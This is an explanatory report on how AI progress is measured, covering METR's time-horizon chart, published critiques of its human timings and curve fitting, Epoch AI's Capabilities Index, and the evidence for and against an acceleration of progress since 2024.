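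On METR's own software tasks, the time a task takes humans predicts well whether models will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian found that this relationship was weak in one range, between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models.

### Work that a program can't score

Every task in version 1.1 has a scoring program, and this probably favors the models. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and works best when a computer can check them. METR writes in its note that any task a program can grade could also be used to train models, so it is hard to build such tasks without overestimating how models perform on real work.

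METR's November update included work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models did improve on the first task. METR rated the newest ones, including Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a trend yet, and Matt Putz of METR expects estimating one to remain difficult.

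Companies' own work shows a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents, models that write and run code on their own, perform inside the company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's new suite.

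*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026), makes the same comparison at 80% success. Faisal gives Naam's estimates as about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes inside Google. Horizons based on METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons instead of using METR's measurements of the models, so errors in the conversion are part of the gap.

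The 80% standard is also a problem because employees may assign tasks that are unclear or that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were like that, a perfect model would have an 80% horizon of zero. The 46% figure is less sensitive to such tasks, and it also suggests a large gap.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

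### Witkin's critique and METR's replies

Nathan Witkin makes the most sweeping criticism of the chart in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that it supports no meaningful conclusions. METR had not commented when the essay appeared, but its note and results page address many of the same points.

Witkin's first objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. He quotes differences from real work that Kwa and colleagues listed in their paper, including that the tasks have automatic scoring, involve no other people or agents, and rarely penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues also scored each task for "messiness", using 16 features of real work, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and reports that models did worse on messier tasks and much worse when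 people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. But the 30% figure is an average over tasks of many lengths, so it can't replace a time horizon. It is better evidence that the horizon would be shorter on messy work than that the measure is meaningless.

Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. Of the original 170 tasks, 97 came from a collection called HCAST, and about a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. This objection became more relevant with version 1.1, because all 73 tasks that METR added came from HCAST, raising its share of the suite from 57% to at least two-thirds. If newer models have seen more of the published solutions than older ones, the trend would look steeper than it should.

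His strongest objections concern the human times. METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks and got about three successful attempts per HCAST task. It paid people by the hour, with a bonus for success and another for the fastest person, so Witkin argues that most of them earned more by working slowly. Epoch AI thought the same pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to tasks that paid better. Neither tested these explanations, and both could be partly right, since METR counts the times of slow successes but discards abandoned attempts.

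METR itself has provided better evidence that the human times are too long. In a test on METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired to be timed. At that rate, a task that takes an outsider five hours would take one of these engineers between 17 minutes and an hour. METR agrees that its times probably overstate what an expert would need on familiar work, but defends the measure as describing the work of a capable newcomer. On that definition, a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace five hours of an experienced engineer's day.

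Defenders of the chart often reply that such errors only move the whole line up or down. Witkin argues that they could also change its slope, because experts might be no faster on one-minute tasks but many times faster on long ones. The true range of task lengths would then be narrower than METR's, and the true doubling time longer. METR answers that its tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error of this kind would not change the doubling time much.

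A rough calculation can test that answer. A 10,000-fold range is 13.3 doublings. If the human times are correct for the shortest tasks but the error grows steadily until they are five times too long for the longest, the true range is 2,000-fold, or 11 doublings. A measured doubling time of seven months would then correspond to a true one of about 8.5 months. If the error for the longest tasks is 18-fold, the true doubling time is about 10 months. Growth would still be exponential and fast, but with the 18-fold error, a forecast that needs five more doublings would be off by more than a year.

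Witkin's last point is that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact, and that the true intervals would be enormous. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals on models' horizons by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, the opposite of the correction Witkin expects.

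The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but one bias remained untested. If the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled than the rest, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the others, and the doubling time could change. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

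## Does twice the time horizon mean twice the capability?

When a model's time horizon doubles, the model completes tasks that take people twice as long, at the same success rate. Many readers implicitly assume that capability rises in proportion to human time when they conclude that the model has become twice as capable, or that the steep curve on METR's chart shows capability growing exponentially. The Epoch Capabilities Index, another summary of AI progress, shows much the same history as a fairly straight line, and no test result can settle which picture is right.

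### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race. An interval scale also has equal steps, so a rise of ten degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming at any starting temperature. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one value twice another, as with length, money and time.

Suppose three temperature readings are 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius. The numbers double each time, but in Fahrenheit they are 50, 68 and 104, and the doubling disappears because the zero of each scale is arbitrary. The second rise is still twice the first in both. Different claims about AI therefore need different scales:

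| Claim | Scale of capability it needs |
|---|---|
| Model A is more capable than model B | Ordinal |
| This release was a bigger leap than the last one | Interval |
| Each year's gain is a fixed multiple of the previous year's | Interval |
| Model A is twice as capable, or capability doubles every few months | Ratio |

"Exponential progress" can mean either of the last two claims, so it needs at least an interval scale.

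Human time is on a ratio scale, but that doesn't put capability on one. Gregory Lewis, a critic of time horizons cited by Nguyen and Fithian, argued in August 2026 that AI capability has no good scale. Lewis compares it with football, where running speed is on a ratio scale and faster players tend to be better, but nobody thinks a player who runs 10% faster is 10% better.

A test score is linked to the trait tested, which is linked to what people care about. Even when these links are loose, they usually preserve the ranking of models, so a higher score is fair evidence of a better model. They preserve the size of the gap between models only if both links are almost exact.

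### Steady or explosive

Lewis plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model completed against the logarithm of its time horizon and found a nearly straight line. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to an increase of about six percentage points in the share of tasks completed.

On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's o3 scored about 66% with a time horizon of about 110 minutes, GPT-5 about 70% with about 137 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75% with about 289 minutes. In the seven months between o3 and Opus 4.5, the score rose by nine points and the horizon grew by a factor of 2.6. A skeptic could chart the scores to show slow progress, while an enthusiast could chart the horizons from the same test runs to show explosive growth.

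A simplified suite helps explain the six points. If its tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from three seconds to 30 hours, they would span about 15 doublings. If each model also solved everything below some length and nothing above it, doubling that length would add one-fifteenth of the tasks, or nearly seven points, to its score. METR's suite doesn't fit these assumptions exactly, but it also covers a very wide range of lengths, so a steady rise in score corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

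The raw score depends on how many easy tasks the suite includes, so it is not a truer scale than the time horizon. If METR doubled the size of the suite by adding one-second tasks that both models solve, o3's score would rise from 66% to 83% and Opus 4.5's from 75% to 87.5%. The gap between them would halve, while their horizons would hardly change.

Better results can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When Lewis edited Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every short task it had failed, its horizon fell by about 25%. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, and a steeper curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Fitting the same slope to every model largely removes the problem.

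### The leap from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

In one example, Lewis considers what would follow if the time horizon were literally an amount of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes in the data Lewis used, and Opus 4.6 had 719. The 426-minute increase between these neighboring versions would then be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

The time horizon of Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and at the bottom of its 95% interval, the step up to it is close to zero. At the 80% success rate, the step is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the puzzle doesn't depend on this one estimate, because Lewis finds that the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 is also larger than all progress before it, at both success rates. He also finds that the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 30 times the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

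When a quantity more than doubles, it gains more in that step than in all the time before. This is unremarkable for training compute, because a calculation is the same unit in every year. For time horizons, the claim becomes strange only when someone says "capability" instead of "minutes".

The choice of scale changes how large the last step looks. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at about four minutes, and Epoch AI publishes index scores for all three models:

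| Measure | GPT-4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Last step as a share of the gain from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, in minutes | 4 | 293 | 719 | 147% |
| Doublings of the horizon above one minute | 2.0 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 21% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 126.2 | 150.0 | 155.0 | 21% |

The last two rows match more closely than the uncertainty in the scores justifies. Still, the index and the logarithm of the horizon show nearly the same pattern across these three models, while the horizon in minutes shows a very different one.

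Lewis allows that the literal reading could be right. People perceive brightness and loudness on a roughly logarithmic scale, and they may judge ability the same way, in which case the true gains are exponential and only seem steady. By that measure, a child who goes from times tables to a mathematics doctorate would have become many thousands of times better at mathematics, and a model could be 100 times better than an average expert while remaining far below the best. Few people who say AI is improving exponentially use "better" in that sense.

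### Why hard tasks take people so long

The exponential growth may come partly from how people work. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the gap between a task's difficulty and the person's ability:

time = 10^(difficulty − ability)

This pattern could arise if each harder task consisted of three tasks from the difficulty level below. If the easiest tasks take 1 minute, tasks at the next four levels take 3, 9, 27 and 81 minutes. A model that climbed one level every six months would improve at a constant rate in levels, but its time horizon would triple every six months.

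Lewis supports this with research on human tests, which finds that the times people take are spread roughly evenly around the average on a logarithmic scale, and that a more able person finishes faster by a roughly constant factor. METR's data partly fit this, since the engineers who maintained its code were much faster than the people it hired. On this account, a task has no fixed length, and a "two-hour task" might have been a one-hour or four-hour task if METR had timed different people.

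The argument doesn't contradict METR's finding that the time humans need for the tasks models complete has grown exponentially. It shows that exponential growth in ability doesn't follow from that finding, but it doesn't prove that ability has grown steadily either. Nobody has measured difficulty in levels independently of time, so the formula is a plausible way to redraw the chart but doesn't show that the original is wrong.

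### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's index does not use human time. Ho, Denain and colleagues built it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) because no single test can track progress for long. Models soon score close to 100% on any given test, and different models take different tests.

The method estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each test, all at once. It assumes that they determine the score through an S-shaped curve:

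log(score/(1 − score)) = α(C − D)

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty, which makes it possible to place models that took different tests on one scale. In an invented example with a slope of 1, model 1 takes only test A and scores 50%, while model 2 scores 88% on test A and 50% on test B. The log-odds of 50% are zero and those of 88% are about 2, so model 2 is 2 units above model 1, and test B is 2 units harder than test A. Model 3 takes only test B and scores 88%, which puts it 2 units above model 2. Models 1 and 3 are therefore 4 units apart, although they have no test in common.

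Real tests differ in how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty. When a model rises from 140 to 150 index points, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a machine learning test, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

The paper fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The current index covers 264 models and 59 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI announced a new statistical method that gives better-justified uncertainty ranges. Neither version uses release dates, so the straight line comes from the scores, not from an assumption about time. Epoch AI finds that the best non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year, while the best scores have risen 14 points a year since reasoning models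 appeared.

### Are all index points equal?

The zero and the unit of the index are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, whereas the original paper gave GPT-5 about 2.65. A score of 160 therefore doesn't mean a model is twice as capable as one with 80.

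Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes its index as linear, meaning that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. For example, when the index launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

The claim has some support. The ratio between two gaps shouldn't change when Epoch AI picks a new zero or unit, or when it adds tests, if the steps really are equal. The table compares the paper's estimates from late 2025 with the data Epoch AI used in September 2026:

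| Model | Share of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, late 2025 | Share in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 53% | 44% |
| GPT-4.5 | 47% | 48% |
| o3 | 87% | 88% |

Two of the three models barely changed position. The third swapped places with GPT-4.5, but their uncertainty ranges overlap. The scale is therefore fairly stable, but this doesn't show that equal steps on it are equal steps in capability.

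Lewis's main objection is that the equal steps come from the assumed S-shaped curve. In the invented example, going from 50% to 88% counts as 2 units on both tests only because the method assumes that every test's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and slope. If each test could have its own rising curve of any shape, the scores would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

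A change of notation shows how much freedom remains. METR's curve from the previous section can be written in terms of the horizon h and the human time t:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b(log₂ h − log₂ t)

This is the index's equation, with log₂ h in place of capability and log₂ t in place of difficulty. METR publishes h, while Epoch AI publishes C, the counterpart of log₂ h. If Epoch AI instead published 2^(C/5), its chart would show capability growing about 7x (2^(14/5)) a year, but the predictions for every model on every test would stay the same. If METR published log₂ h, its chart would show a nearly straight line.

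That 7x is close to METR's figure of 6.9x a year, but the agreement isn't independent evidence, because the rule of 5 points per doubling came from comparing the two measures. Ho and colleagues did find that the index tracks the logarithm of the horizon well, with a straight line accounting for 85% of the variation (an R-squared of 0.85). The median R-squared for single tests with enough data was 0.62.

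Lewis also doubts the data. The index treats each of its roughly 50 tests as a single question and has no score for most pairs of model and test, whereas a test of human ability may have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers. Schools face the same problem when they combine tests for different ages into one scale. Depending on the method, children's learning appears to speed up or slow down as they get older. People who write AI tests also design them to distinguish between current models, so the scale changes as the models do.

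Ho and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits and write that one number cannot fully describe a model. For example, in their results, Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming test and worse on a test that uses images. Splitting one test into two similar halves would double its weight in the index, even though the answers would be the same.

The index can therefore be used to rank models and to show whether scores on these tests are rising faster than before. The claim that AI capability itself is growing linearly fails for the same reason as the claim that it is growing exponentially.

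### Where a doubling is easier

Nguyen and Fithian, unlike Lewis, keep human time as the unit. They ask whether multiplying a task's human time by a given factor adds the same difficulty for AI models at every length. METR's method assumes that each doubling does. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate the shape of the relationship from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks, requiring only that longer tasks never be easier on average.

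Their curve is close to a straight line for most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for the models. A model with a 15-minute horizon therefore performs much like one with a 4-minute horizon at any task length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is also much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's logarithmic chart.

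To test the new curve on tasks not used to fit it, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. They compared its errors on 12 measures with those of a baseline, a version of METR's method that gives every model the same slope. The baseline did better than METR's usual method on 11 of the 12 measures, and the new curve did better than the baseline on all 12.

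Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which were largely from the period around GPT-4. Some of these models' estimates moved outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the most capable models, so the correction matters more for comparing 2023 with 2025 than for judging the latest models.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model, which they displayed without using human time. One extra unit of ability raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task. When they rescaled these scores and plotted them as powers of two, they almost reproduced METR's chart, with an R-squared of 0.996. The rescaled scores matched METR's chart more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved time horizons did.

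This result partly supports both sides. METR's chart shows very well how models rank and how far apart they are in log-odds on these tasks, so its steps are not an artifact of a few human timings. But the ability score rises in a nearly straight line and looks explosive only when plotted as a power of two. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that, if the relationship with human time bends, METR's figures are better described as ability scores than as time horizons.

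The log-odds also give "twice the horizon" a concrete meaning. GPT-5's horizons at 50% and 80% success imply a slope b of about 0.6. With that slope, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success on any task by e^0.6, or about 1.8:

| Success rate before | Success rate after the horizon doubles |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 90% | 94% |

The gain is large but it isn't a doubling, except that failures on the easiest tasks fall by nearly half.

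### Five questions for any such measure

The same method could measure models against other yardsticks, such as price or physical effort. Nguyen and Fithian list five questions that decide whether the result measures what readers think it does. They assume that the answers to the first three are favorable and test only the last two. Evidence from other sources bears on all five for METR's chart:

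| Question | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Do the tasks represent real ones? | Only partly, since METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work |
| Do one number per model and one per task capture the results? | Fairly well, although models from different companies have different strengths |
| Does the yardstick have the same clear meaning for every task, and has someone measured it well? | Doubtful for long tasks, which rely heavily on experts' guesses |
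| Does the yardstick predict which tasks the models find hard? | Strongly for software overall, weakly between 2 and 30 minutes |
| Do equal steps on the yardstick mean equal steps in difficulty? | Roughly, except between 2 and 30 minutes |

The last answer covers tasks of up to about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship may not hold for longer tasks, where the curve could flatten or steepen again. A doubling from 40 hours to 80 may therefore be easier or harder than one from 4 hours to 8. Checking would require fitting a flexible curve to data from METR's enlarged suite of November 2026, which includes these longer tasks.

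### The case for using time

Hours are easier to interpret than index points because people already know what an hour is and what it costs. If a programmer earns $100 an hour, a four-hour task costs $400 and an eight-hour task costs $800, so doubling the human time doubles the value of one completed task. Interpreted this way, the time horizon doesn't need to be a scale of intelligence.

But the price applies to a single task, and total value also depends on how many such tasks exist, how often the model fails and how long people spend checking its work. Measured productivity has changed much less than time horizons have. Lewis notes that METR's studies of software developers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speedup, with many caveats, while horizons rose about fivefold, from about one hour to about five.

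The exponential trend in human time has held up better than its interpretation. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's curve with a better one but do not challenge the exponential growth, and METR itself trusts the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon. Lewis, however, questions whether equal distances on the logarithmic chart are equal gains in ability, and a straighter or better-measured line would not show whether they are.

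Lewis thinks economic figures are the least bad summary, because they measure something people care about directly. The price customers will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is.

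## Is AI progress speeding up, or does that depend on the dates and curve chosen?

Between March 2025 and November 2026, METR's headline doubling time for the time horizon fell from about seven months to about 3.6 months. This drop doesn't by itself show that progress on these tasks nearly doubled in speed, because new models came out in between, METR changed its tasks, and the shorter estimates often cover only recent years. Scores in software and mathematics seem to have risen faster since 2024, but the size of the speedup depends heavily on the tasks and dates chosen.

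### From seven months to 3.6

At first, adding new models alone did little to change the estimated doubling time. The best model in the first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa and colleagues added the stronger o3 in a later version, but the doubling time stayed at about seven months. Both versions noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

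In January 2026, when METR released version 1.1 of its task suite, it published doubling times for three periods on both the old tasks and the new ones:

| Models released | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6x a year) | 196 days (3.6x) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6x) | 131 days (6.9x) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10x) | 89 days (17x) |

Comparing figures within a row shows the effect of new tasks, apart from small differences in which models METR included, and comparing them within a column shows the effect of a later starting date. New tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth in the lower two rows, while moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cut it roughly in half.

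The first row didn't change because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. Total growth from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 therefore stayed almost the same. But the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, so the new estimates put less of that growth before 2023 and more of it after.

The new tasks added about three-quarters of a doubling to the measured growth between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Roughly four-fifths of that came from a lower estimate for GPT-4, a model from March 2023, and the rest from a higher estimate for Opus 4.5. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones, and considers the new suite better overall.

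A widely read post about version 1.1 said that horizons were now growing about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024. That 10x corresponds to a doubling every 3.5 months, a compromise between the roughly four months fitted to models from 2024 and 2025 and the roughly three months fitted to models from 2025 alone. METR's own fits to the same suite give 6.9x a year for models since 2023 and 17x for models since 2024, and the only 10x in the table is for the original tasks.

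When Kinniment and colleagues published METR's November 2026 update, the models and tasks had changed again, and most of the human times were experts' estimates. Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is shorter than the 131 days since 2023 on version 1.1 but longer than the 89 days since 2024. A reader who sees only "3.6 months" can't tell which comparison is fair.

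News coverage made the comparison harder. Newsroom America wrote that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but that was the pace of only the most recent models. Readers who compare that figure with 3.6 months will see almost no change, although a 3.6-month doubling time is about twice as fast as the headline trend of seven months.

### Choices that change the slope

Trends fitted to short periods respond quickly to new models, but they also magnify errors. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons on METR's original tasks had doubled every 135 days so far that year, every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days historically. Those figures imply an average of about 160 days since the start of 2024. Five months later, METR's fit to the same tasks and period gave 109 days. Part of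 the difference comes from Opus 4.5, which was released in November with twice GPT-5's horizon, and part may come from different fitting methods.

Errors in the human completion times assigned to long tasks affect the newest models' time horizons most. In *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note for METR (2026), the statistician Alexander Barry compared experts' estimates with measured times for tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. With errors that large, the tasks listed as longest are more likely to have been overestimated. Barry's rough correction lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, but he could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

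A 30% reduction is about half a doubling. If it applied only to the newest model, it would lengthen the estimated doubling time by about 7% for a trend covering eight doublings and by about 35% for a trend covering two. Such an error therefore matters far more to a claim about the past year than to one about the past several years.

Barry also described a mistake that METR had fixed on March 3, 2026. A penalty in METR's software made each model's success curve too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. That made the trend look steeper than it was. The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

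Other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, but Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the curve. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on all 228 tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes without the 34 public tasks. Most of that gap came from a handful of machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry treats the gap as a sign of how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

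Analysts usually fit the trend only to models that set a record when they came out. This can bias the slope, because a lucky result makes a model more likely to be included. If companies release models more often, they get more chances at a lucky result, so progress can look faster even if the models improve at the same pace.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked for this by preparing its data in four ways. One used only record-setting models, another used every main numbered release from three companies, and two weighted each day equally, however many models came out around it. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

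A combined trend can also accelerate when none of its parts does. The writer Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic's 10x, so their total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5x every year, while another starts with 10 and grows 10x every year, their total grows 4.2x in the first year, 5.1x in the second and 6.6x in the third. A line through record-setting models could steepen in the same way when a faster-improving developer takes the lead.

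Errors that affect all models about equally change the slope much less. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, changes that moved horizons by up to 2.3x moved doubling times by less than 10%. A 2.3x error is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date of reaching any threshold by about five months at 131 days per doubling. But the doubling time is this stable only if the models and dates stay the same. Moving the start from 2023 to 2024 changes it by about a third.

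### Four curves that fit equally well

A doubling time also assumes that growth is exponential. The statistician Jonas Moss tested that assumption in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, using the results from version 1.1. Moss gave every model an ability score and every task a difficulty, as exam designers do with students and questions, and let ability follow one of four curves over time. All four fitted the data about equally well, but they led to very different forecasts:

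| Ability over time | What it means for the horizon | Reaches one month of work | Reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Fixed doubling time | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | Doubling time can shrink or grow | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | Doubling time shrinks | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Growth levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

These are central estimates at 50% success. The straight line and the quadratic differ by ten months on the first threshold and by more than two and a half years on the second, a threshold some forecasters associate with AI that can automate coding. Moss's straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's figure. The other curves have no single doubling time.

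The power law allowed for growth either faster or slower than exponential, and the data did not support slower growth. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The estimated date barely moved from the one assumed at the start, so the data contained almost no information about when that would happen.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to 2019, and that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four curves to the full data and again found little difference between them. Including models older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) introduced a kink that no single smooth curve followed well. Moss prefers to leave out the earliest models, since it isn't clear that results from 2019 help predict 2028.

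Moss and METR also disagreed about 80% horizons. Tasks that take people the same time vary a lot in how hard they are for AI, so Moss calculated one horizon for a task of typical difficulty and another for a task picked at random. For one recent model, these were about 110 minutes and 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Kwa and Barry replied that METR's method is already closer to the random-task definition, and Moss withdrew the claim that the method measured typical tasks.

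Barry's model, which resembles Moss's, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. In Moss's forecasts, the stricter definition delays the one-month threshold by 11 months on the quadratic curve and 20 months on the straight line.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI first reported that in April 2024 growth in the best score on its Capabilities Index sped up by 90%, and that in October growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40%. OpenAI released its first reasoning models between those dates, in September.

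The scores behind the first finding show how much the starting date matters. The table follows the record from one model to the next:

| Period | Best score at the start | Best score at the end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2023 | 109.0 (GLaM) | 125.8 (GPT-4) | 13 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | 125.8 (GPT-4) | 127.3 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 1 |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | 127.3 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 146.8 (o3) | 19 |
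| April to November 2025 | 146.8 (o3) | 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 12 |

The record rose about 8 points a year on average over the first two periods and about 17 over the last two, which is the near-doubling that Epoch AI found. But the pace before GPT-4 was already 13 points a year, close to the pace at the end of 2025. Much of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from comparing later progress with the slow year after GPT-4. Someone who sees that year as a pause between two waves of progress will find a smaller speedup than someone who sees it as the normal pace of the time. The early scores are also uncertain, with GPT-4's 90% range running from about 115 to 133 points.

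In April 2026, Epoch AI tested the idea more carefully on four measures of AI progress, using data from 2023 onward. It fitted eight curves, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity, to the early part of each data series and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. It then added one more data point and repeated the test. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index that Epoch AI built from mathematics tests.

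Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions on those three. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the current growth rate precisely. It also notes that developers increased their use of reinforcement learning and of computing power for answering questions at about the same time, so the data don't isolate reasoning as the cause.

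The fourth measure, the machine learning test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes any acceleration hard to detect.

Gregory Lewis offers another explanation for the bend. If tests from 2024 and later separate the best current models more sharply than older tests did, the same real improvement could produce a larger gain on both Epoch AI's index and METR's horizon. Their agreement would then reflect a shared flaw and would not be independent confirmation.

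METR's switch to version 1.1 partly supports Lewis. METR added long tasks because the best models had nearly exhausted the old ones, and the measured doubling time fell by a fifth. But the new tasks can't fully explain the bend in the curve, because it also appeared on the original tasks, where the doubling time was 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024.

Even a fixed set of tasks can have quirks. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so a horizon should grow unusually fast as it crosses that range. On version 1.1, the record rose from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 to 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in just under two years, doubling every 174 days. It then rose from 60 minutes to 320 in nine months, doubling every 113 days. Growth was slower in the period that included the flat stretch, so correcting for it would make the acceleration larger.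 This comparison uses only three models, but it suggests that the shape of METR's suite did not create the acceleration.

The evidence for a speedup in 2024 is therefore good for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, but thin elsewhere. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons doubling every two to six months on several tests of software, mathematics and scientific knowledge. In self-driving, they doubled only about once every 20 months, or 0.6 times a year. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but fast exponential growth does not by itself show that progress is speeding up.

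### Acceleration as a multiplier on research

In November 2026 many headline writers began using "acceleration" differently, to mean how much faster AI companies make progress because AI does part of their research. A multiplier of 2 means a company advances as far in one month as it otherwise would in two.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best-known estimate. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3x to 3x. METR also judged that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further.

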